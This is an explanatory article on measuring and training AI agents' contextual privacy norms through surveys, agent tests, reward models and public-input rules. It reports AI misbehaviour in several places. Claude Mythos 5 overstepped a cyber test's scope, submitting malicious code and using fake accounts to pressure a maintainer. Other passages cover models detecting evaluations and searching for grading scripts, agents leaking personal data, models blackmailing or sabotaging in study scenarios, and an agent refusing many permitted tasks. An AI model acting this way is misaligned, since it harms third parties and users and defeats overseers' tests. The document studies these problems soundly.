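When people disagree, no system that gives everyone the same answer can match them all. In Anna's eight contexts, the larger side has 90, 60, 80, 70, 60, 70, 90 and 80 percent of the answers, so a system that gave the majority answer every time would match an average of 75 percent of individual answers. A score of 72 percent, which would be poor on an arithmetic test, is therefore close to the maximum here.

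A similar limit for CIDER follows from how often its participants agreed. If a share p of people give the more common answer, two people chosen at random agree with probability

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Agreement between participants in the same context averaged 0.59. At that rate, a system that gives every user the same answer for each version of a message in each context can match at most (1 + √(2 × 0.59 − 1)) / 2, or about 71 percent, of users' judgments. Guo and colleagues do not report this ceiling, which is calculated here from the agreement rate. The calculation assumes that people disagree equally about every message and that the participants' rate of agreement holds for the wider population.

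The first of these assumptions makes the ceiling too high. If agreement were 0.50 for half of the messages and 0.68 for the rest, it would still average 0.59, but the ceilings would be 50 and 80 percent, which average 65 percent. Agreement in CIDER ranged from 0.40 to 1.00 across contexts, although some of that variation is chance, since each context had only about five participants. The true ceiling is probably between 62 percent, which the fixed rule achieves, and 71 percent.

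GPT-5.4's score without a history, 61.87 percent, was therefore closer to the best possible than it looks. With a history, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded 71 percent, though only slightly, which was possible because they could give different people different answers. This suggests that they predicted individuals at least as well as they would have by always predicting the majority view.

Guo and colleagues tested this advantage more directly by comparing GPT-5.4's predictions with the average answer of other participants in the same context. GPT-5.4 did at least as well in 71.7 percent of cases, but the scoring put the average at a disadvantage. Suppose 80 percent of people accept a message, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Predicting 0.8 for everyone is off by 0.32 on average, whereas predicting 1 is off by 0.20. Rounding the group's average to a yes or no would have made the comparison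 fairer.

Personal predictions have an accuracy ceiling too, because people don't always repeat their own answers. If 80 percent of answers stayed the same on a second occasion, the formula implies that a system that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right about 89 percent of the time. CIDER's participants answered only once, so the actual ceiling for its data is unknown.

### Why a good answer doesn't guarantee good conduct

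CIDER measures whether a model can predict people's answers. It would be a mistake to read the scores as a measure of how the same model would behave with access to someone's email. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answering a question about a situation differs from acting in it in four ways:

- Inputs: a vignette states the important facts in a few sentences. An agent has to find them among messages, files and calendar entries, most of which are irrelevant.
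- Outputs: a questionnaire usually offers a few options. An agent composes its own actions, and several harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful one.
- Interaction: a questionnaire usually ends after one answer. An agent sees what happens after each step and adjusts, so mistakes can build up.
- Processing: the software around an agent gives it memory, tools and instructions for planning, all of which can change how the model reaches a decision.

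Anna's vignette states that her manager doesn't know about her disease. An agent with a real mailbox would have to infer this by noticing that Anna has never mentioned it to her manager, while also trying to find a free hour on Thursday.

The most relevant evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite comes from studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. In another study, standard training with human feedback improved a badly behaved model's answers in chat but not its conduct in tasks. Some of their other evidence is weaker. For instance, a model with access to tools scored 27.3 percent on a set of questions involving time, while a similar model without tools scored 3.9 percent. That shows a difference in ability, but the two models could still follow the same norms.

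They acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary and the question open. They also exempt tests that claim only to measure whether models can predict human judgments, so their criticism doesn't apply to CIDER when researchers interpret it as such a test.

A security incident in July 2026 provided a more direct comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could attack computer networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, described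 by AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in a simulation. They observed the model's actions and also asked it about the situation. The model frequently attacked even where its answer was that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

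This is strong evidence that a correct answer to a separate question doesn't guarantee correct conduct, because the same model answered correctly and acted incorrectly. The evidence doesn't show how large the gap would be for office correspondence. During the task, the model also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The direct question may have led it to examine a point it had overlooked while pursuing its goal.

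### Fifteen agents with access to personal data

*Capable but Careless*, the study with the brunch invitation, tested conduct much closer to Anna's case. It gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks in a simulated set of apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each task specified which items the agent's output had to include and which it had to leave out.

The agents included all the required items in 68.8 percent of tasks on average, and leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9 percent. The two measures were only weakly related:

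| Agent | Included all required items | Leaked something | Refused | Leaked, when it attempted the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 have similar leakage rates, but GPT-5.4 avoided many leaks by refusing the task. The last column corrects for this by dividing the leakage rate by the share of tasks the agent didn't refuse. For GPT-5.4, this gives 18.8 / (1 − 0.419) = 32.4 percent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the two best predictors in CIDER, but as agents they leaked in about a third and over half of the tasks they attempted, respectively. The two tests used different scenarios and standards, so this contrast is only suggestive.

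In this main experiment, the agents received the contents of the apps as structured text and produced one final action. *Capable but Careless* also had Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 operate the apps themselves on a subset of 50 tasks. Opus leaked in six of the 14 runs in which it produced an output (43 percent), and Sonnet in eight of 10. In one run, someone called Nora had asked for a status update. Opus switched between the to-do list and her messages for 13 steps, then sent her all 12 to-do items, including reminders about a vet and a plumber.

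Both rates are higher than in the main experiment, but they are imprecise. For six leaks in 14 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 21 to 67 percent. Many other runs ended before the agent produced anything, so the completed runs may not be typical.

An automated search selected scenarios in which other AI agents had disclosed too much, so the overall rates don't estimate how often agents leak information in ordinary use. The lists of forbidden items also came from the people and models that built the test, with no survey of what the public finds acceptable. A factorial survey could measure that.

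### Building a test in which the agent must act

A test of conduct needs norms for each piece of information an agent might include. It isn't enough to ask whether including a detail is acceptable, because people may accept a detail without thinking it necessary. The survey also has to ask whether leaving it out is acceptable. For Anna's own agent writing to her manager to reschedule, the results could look like this:

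| Information | Accept including it | Accept leaving it out | Rule for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna can't make the call | 98% | 10% | Must share |
| She is unwell | 80% | 75% | Either is fine |
| She has ulcerative colitis | 30% | 95% | Must not share |

Here the researcher decided beforehand to penalize a choice only if at least 70 percent of people reject it. A stricter threshold would leave more details unscored.

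The next step is to turn the vignette into an environment where the agent can act. Anna's diagnosis could appear in a message from a pharmacy, among newsletters, invoices and invitations. The manager emails to ask for a new time, and no instruction mentions privacy. The agent can reply, ask Anna or do nothing. As in the factorial survey, other versions change the recipient or the purpose, while the rest of the mailbox stays the same.

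Researchers should check everything the agent sends, not just its reply. An agent could write a discreet email and then title the new calendar invitation "Call (moved due to colitis)". They should also check failed attempts. In one run described in *Capable but Careless*, an agent exposed medical information during a failed calendar action. A test that scored only completed tasks would have missed this.

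The search for disclosures can be partly automated. Ebead and colleagues search for the exact private detail and have a language model read the conversation for reworded versions. When the two methods disagree, a person decides.

Their test also shows how to include pressure from the other party in a conversation. Two language models converse, and one has private information that the other tries to get. The scenarios vary whether the situation requires the information and whether the person asking is entitled to it. For example, a student who is due a refund should give their bank details to the billing office, which needs them for the refund, but not to a fellow student who asks. A model therefore can't pass both cases by always refusing or always sharing.

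In the basic version, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, the model holding the information always shared it with the right person. It always withheld the information when the situation didn't require sharing and the person asking had no relevant role. It did worse when the need was real but the wrong person was asking. In a conversation about a citizenship application, the model played a woman who at first questioned a caller posing as an immigration officer, but gave him her Social Security number after he warned that delay threatened her status. A test for Anna's agent could similarly have a colleague insist that the personnel department needs the diagnosis today. The models were playing people protecting their own data, so an agent acting for someone else may respond differently.

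Agents don't behave the same way every time, so each context needs repeated runs. With 100 runs, the margin of error for a leakage rate is at most about 10 percentage points. It is better to vary the names, the illness and the irrelevant messages between runs, because repeating the same mailbox 100 times would reveal little about how the agent behaves with other mailboxes.

The agent should also be tested with the instructions it will have in practice. When *Capable but Careless* required three agents to list the recipient and the relevant norms before writing, leakage in the tasks they attempted fell from 51.7 to 16.2 percent on average. A test with different instructions could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how the deployed system behaves.

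In a separate session, researchers can show the same model the original vignette and ask whether the disclosure is acceptable. Suppose the model rejects the disclosure in 95 of 100 answers but names the disease in 40 of 100 tasks. It has evidently learned the norm, so more survey data would probably do little to fix the problem. If it accepts the disclosure when asked and also names the disease in the tasks, it more likely hasn't learned the norm.

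The test itself also needs testing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest trying it on systems that researchers have trained to behave badly. For Anna's case, one such agent could always disclose the diagnosis and another could disclose it only under pressure. If either scores well, the test isn't measuring discretion. The test environment should have no connection to real mailboxes or the internet. AISI used to allow internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests but no longer does.

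### When a model recognizes the test

An agent that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that reason about how a test works and search for the scripts that will grade them. A model can notice a test without behaving differently, but covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

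Looking for remarks about being tested in a model's output is not a reliable way to tell whether it has recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

Leaks in a test should therefore count for more than restraint. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated, since that reasoning may be wrong, as it was in the July incident. Good behavior is much weaker evidence when the test is obvious. A test is easy to recognize if every message in the mailbox concerns a medical secret, or if the company has no history before last Monday. Researchers can make the environment more ordinary, but they also need to compare the results with messages sampled from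 agents in real use. If an agent names illnesses in 2 percent of test runs and in 10 percent of comparable real messages, its developer should rely on the rate in the real messages.

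## Turning survey norms into training targets and written rules

A developer whose agent fails such a test can use the survey results to change the agent's behavior. The developer can train a model on the majority's answer for each context, or on the share of people who approve. The developer can also use the answers to build a reward model, which scores an agent's replies during training, or turn them into written rules.

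### Majority labels and soft labels

A majority label marks each context as acceptable or unacceptable, based on most respondents' answers. Ninety percent approve of Anna's own agent telling her doctor what disease she has if the purpose is treatment, and 60 percent approve if it is scheduling. Both contexts are labeled "acceptable", so a model trained on the labels learns to predict that label with equal confidence for both. A developer who later wants to allow only widely accepted disclosures can't use the labels to distinguish the two contexts.

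A soft label keeps the share. If p is the share of respondents who approve and q is the model's prediction of that share, the usual training loss is

loss = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

Training adjusts the model to make the loss as small as possible. The slope of the loss with respect to q is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is smallest at q = p. With 60 percent approval, the loss is 0.693 for a prediction of 0.5, 0.673 for 0.6 and 0.984 for 0.9, and the model therefore learns to predict 0.6. With a majority label, p would be 1, and the loss would keep falling as the prediction rose towards 1.

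The developer doesn't have to calculate the shares, because training on 100 individual answers, 60 yes and 40 no, gives the same average loss as training on a share of 60 percent. But the model learns 60 percent only if it distinguishes this context from the others. If it ignores purpose, it will predict 75 percent for both of the contexts above, the average of 90 and 60.

Soft labels are suitable for training a model's predictions but not an agent's actions. An agent that learned to tell the doctor the name of the disease in six out of ten runs would be following nobody's norm, because its choice would depend on chance.

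### Reward models and written rules

In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, a reward model or a simple program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers often train the reward model on people's choices between two replies, using the Bradley–Terry formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is a reply's score. If 60 percent of respondents prefer "She is unwell" to naming the disease, the two scores end up 0.41 apart. If 90 percent prefer it, they end up 2.2 apart. The scores therefore preserve the size of the majority, but an agent that always sends the highest-scoring reply will behave the same way in both cases. The scores also don't show whether people find the winning reply acceptable.

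The reward model also needs the context as input. If it were trained on yes/no answers but given only the text of the reply, it would predict 40 percent approval, the average across Anna's eight contexts, whether the reply went to a doctor or a manager.

Pooling answers from different groups causes a similar problem. Suppose that 60 percent of people use AI agents, and that 90 percent of users but only 15 percent of non-users accept a disclosure. A reward model trained on the pooled answers would learn 60 percent approval, which describes neither group. If the developer also gives it each respondent's group, it can learn both figures. The developer must then decide whose view counts when a user's agent writes about a non-user. The agent may also not know which group someone belongs to, and guessing nationality from a name, for instance, would be stereotyping.

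Written rules have the advantage that people can read and dispute them. A developer might turn the approval rates in Anna's case into this rule: "If you work for the user and a doctor asks about her illness in order to treat it, you may name it. Otherwise, say only that she is unwell." This rule reflects the interactions between the factors. A rule drawn from the main effects alone, such as "be more open when the purpose is medical", would be backwards in the manager's case.

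Rules leave out the approval rates, and their wording needs interpretation. For example, it's unclear whether a nurse at the company clinic counts as a doctor. To help clarify this, a researcher can add the nurse to the survey as another recipient and revise the rule to match the answers.

### How much approval an action needs

An agent with perfect knowledge of the approval rates still needs a rule for acting on them. Suppose a wrongful disclosure is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, because Anna can always provide the diagnosis later but can't take it back. If the agent knows nothing else about her wishes, it can treat the share who approve, p, as the probability that naming the disease is right. When a wrongful refusal costs 1, the expected cost of naming the disease is 4(1 − p) and the expected cost of withholding the name is p. Naming it is better when

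4(1 − p) < p, or p > 0.8

More generally, the threshold is the cost of a wrongful disclosure divided by the sum of the two costs. In Anna's eight contexts, this gives:

| Approval | Number of contexts | Expected cost of naming the disease | Expected cost of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 2 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

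The agent should therefore name the disease in only one context, when it works for Anna and tells her doctor for her treatment. Majority rule would allow disclosure in three contexts, because it implicitly treats the two errors as equally bad.

A survey of what people find acceptable doesn't provide the ratio of four, but researchers could also ask how bad each mistake would be. The ratio should vary with the situation. If Anna has collapsed and a doctor needs to know what is wrong with her, a wrongful refusal might be four times as bad as a wrongful disclosure. The threshold would then fall to 20 percent.

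The agent can also ask Anna. Suppose asking always reveals what she wants, and the interruption and delay count as a loss of 0.5, half that of a wrongful refusal. Asking then has the lowest expected loss when approval is between 50 and 87.5 percent. The agent would name the disease in the context with 90 percent approval, ask in the two with 60 percent, and withhold the name in the other five.

Asking works best when people disagree with each other but each has a settled view. It isn't enough when the information belongs to someone else, such as the friend who wrote to Anna about his divorce. Information about Anna's illness likewise belongs to her, so her employer's agent should ask her about it, even though it takes instructions from the employer. If she doesn't answer in time, the agent can tell the manager only that she can't make the call.

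Asking people too many questions makes their answers less reliable, and the survey on data permissions showed that people readily share data a task doesn't need. An agent should ask only when people disagree about the norm or a mistake would be serious.

OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version asks models to state their assumption or check with the user when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask first if the bank details have changed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz quotes a passage that warns models against treating a prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already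 made". By that standard, 90 percent approval justifies only a default that applies until Anna says otherwise, and it does not count as her consent.

### Training for contextual integrity

Researchers have already used reinforcement learning to teach models what information is appropriate to share in a given context. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation, describes a method that has a model reason explicitly about the context and rewards it for respecting contextual integrity. Training on only about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure on PrivacyLens, and the model remained useful for its tasks.

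The reward has to depend on usefulness as well as discretion, because if it only penalized disclosures, an agent that never answered would score as well as one that replied discreetly. In Anna's case, a reply could earn 1 point for telling the manager that she can't make the call and lose 4 points for naming the disease. "Anna is unwell and can't make the call" would then score 1, the same message with the diagnosis would score −3, and no reply would score 0.

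The small training set is encouraging because a factorial survey could provide human judgments for 700 contexts. At 384 answers per context, that would take 268,800 ratings, or about 9,000 people judging 30 vignettes each. Synthetic examples are much cheaper, but their norms come from the person or model that generated them. A developer could use synthetic examples for most of the training and save the survey answers for contexts where the right reply is in doubt.

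Because PrivacyLens covers only violations, the result doesn't show that a trained model still gives doctors the information they need. Developers should also compare training with a simpler remedy, such as instructing the model to list the recipient and the relevant norms before writing, as in *Capable but Careless*.

This kind of training can also use standards other than public opinion. Hu, Li and colleagues' *Context Reasoner*, cited in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to improve compliance with privacy and safety requirements. A legal duty can conflict with a survey norm, for instance if the law requires a company to record why an employee was absent but most people think it shouldn't. A reward based only on survey approval would then train the agent to break the law.

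### Why labels may not be enough

A set of labeled vignettes shows a model which actions people accept, but not why. Experiments at Anthropic, reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), suggest that this may be a serious weakness. The researchers tried to stop Claude models from blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional situations that gave them an incentive to do so. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it still misbehaved.

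| Training examples | Size | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, with acceptable actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Situations like the test, with ethical reasons for the actions | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

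Training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of conduct. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of these audits, even though in its training conversations the user, not the AI, had to decide what to do.

Many of the examples that resembled the test also contained reasons, so reasons alone don't explain this advantage. The advice examples also differed from the test in form, so the model couldn't improve just by learning to recognize the test situations. The quality of the reasoning still mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues produced the advice by having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehavior on the test was 19 percent.

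A model trained on thousands of vignettes about illness might do well on a vignette test and still leak a diagnosis in the title of a calendar invitation. Adding reasons to the labels should help, for example that a manager needs to know when Anna will be available but not what disease she has. Researchers can ask respondents for their reasons, because a model might invent plausible reasons that respondents don't hold. The examples should also take many forms, including emails, calendar entries and conversations in which a user asks whether to tell a manager about a colleague's illness. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of tools improved training results even when the model didn't need the tools.

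This extrapolates from blackmail and sabotage, which nearly everybody condemns. General principles are probably less helpful where people split 60 to 40. A model can learn why privacy matters without learning that people object more to a manager who asks about treatment than to one who wants to reschedule. Such details have to come from the survey answers. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that combining principles with examples of good conduct works best, though they worked mainly with two of Anthropic's smaller classes of model.

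### How public input has reached written rules

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a model. The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic trains a model to follow written principles. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, such as "AI should be respectful," and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275.

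To choose among them, they grouped the participants by how they voted, which produced two opinion groups, and calculated a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s in group 1) × P(agree with s in group 2)

A principle that 60 percent of each group supports scores 0.36. If 90 percent of one group and 15 percent of the other support it, it scores only 0.135, even though overall support could still be 60 percent. The researchers accepted scores of 0.723 or higher, which requires about 85 percent support in each group if both support the principle equally. They chose this cutoff to give the public constitution 95 ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic used at the time.

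About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so the lower bias is only indirect evidence that public input had the intended effect.

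Broad principles like these give little guidance on what to tell Anna's manager, since a respectful reply might name the disease or leave it out. The researchers also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. A new round would need to include such statements, since an agent with email access can report illegal activity.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries instead judged particular answers. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with people about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. That figure may overstate how well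 people's views match the Model Spec, because the reasoning model had earlier been trained on human preference data.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as the value participants would place on recognizing indirect signs of suicidal intent. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the proposed rules expressed what they meant.

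This procedure is closer to a factorial survey, because people judged cases and the rules came afterwards. But OpenAI chose prompts that people were likely to disagree about, so their answers don't show which feature of a case affected their judgments.

The October 2026 Model Spec covers more of what an agent needs to know. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new default on following relevant social norms. The Spec also requires contextual integrity by name. KIberblick gives the example of a user who once told the model that she was pregnant. The model must not reveal this in a draft addressed to her colleagues. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes.

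An open invitation to comment attracts people with strong views, who may not represent those affected. A factorial survey could test the pregnancy rule more systematically by changing the recipient from colleagues to the manager who has to arrange maternity cover, or by stating that the user has already announced the pregnancy at work. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are obvious and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Surveys can find better examples, especially cases where changing one detail reverses the majority's judgment.

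### Whether approval makes conduct right

All these methods use people's approval as a guide to how an agent should behave, but approval doesn't make conduct right. People can be prejudiced, badly informed or indifferent to harm to others. The Swiss voters who rejected Turkish applicants for citizenship expressed a common attitude, and a system trained on their decisions would have learned to discriminate.

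Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity includes a test for when an established norm should give way to a new practice. The test starts with a presumption in favor of the norm, since it may reflect long experience of what protects people. Whoever applies the test then compares how the norm and the new practice affect people's interests, freedom, equality and power over each other, and then how well each serves the purposes of the context, such as healing patients in medicine. If the new practice is clearly better, it should replace the norm.

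Suppose that companies routinely tell managers which employees take antidepressants, and that 85 percent of people accept this. A new agent breaks the norm by telling managers only who is absent and for how long. The established norm exposes employees to discrimination and gives managers more power over them, but managers need only the dates to organize the work. By Nissenbaum's test, the agent's practice should replace the norm, even though most people accept the norm.

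The test doesn't settle every dispute, because people can disagree about what a context is for. A bus company might reply that its purposes include safety and that managers need to know when a driver takes a sedating drug. Someone still has to judge whether that justifies naming the drug or only reporting that the driver is unfit to drive. They can't decide this from the approval rate, but with the test they can at least see what the two sides have to argue about.

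Minorities have particular reason to distrust majority approval, because the people most harmed by a disclosure may be few. Group-aware consensus protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough questions to form an opinion group. Suppose there are two opinion groups, people with a chronic illness make up 5 percent of each, and all of them object to a rule that everyone else supports. The rule still scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, far above the cutoff Huang and colleagues used.

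A developer can guard against this by surveying the people most affected separately and requiring their approval too. If 90 percent of the public but only 55 percent of people with a chronic illness accept an agent telling a doctor about the disease, the agent should ask before naming it. However, any group with a veto can also block disclosures that would help others, and the developer has to choose which groups get one. Some protections, such as a ban on using health information to decide whom to dismiss, should not depend on survey results.

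Defenders of public input can reply that an agent needs some default, and that without public input, developers will choose it alone. Huang and colleagues cite Gabriel's (2020) argument that the task is to find principles people widely regard as fair, not to discover the true moral theory. People may accept a result they disagree with if the procedure was fair. This is a good reason to consult the public, but it supports a result only if the procedure was fair. In both projects, the organizers kept a good deal of control. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI and decided which statements to remove. OpenAI was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions, and it acknowledges that a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

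A developer therefore remains responsible for the rules it adopts, even when it bases them on survey results. The results make its choices easier to challenge if it publishes each affected group's approval rates alongside the rules and explains any departure from what most people wanted.
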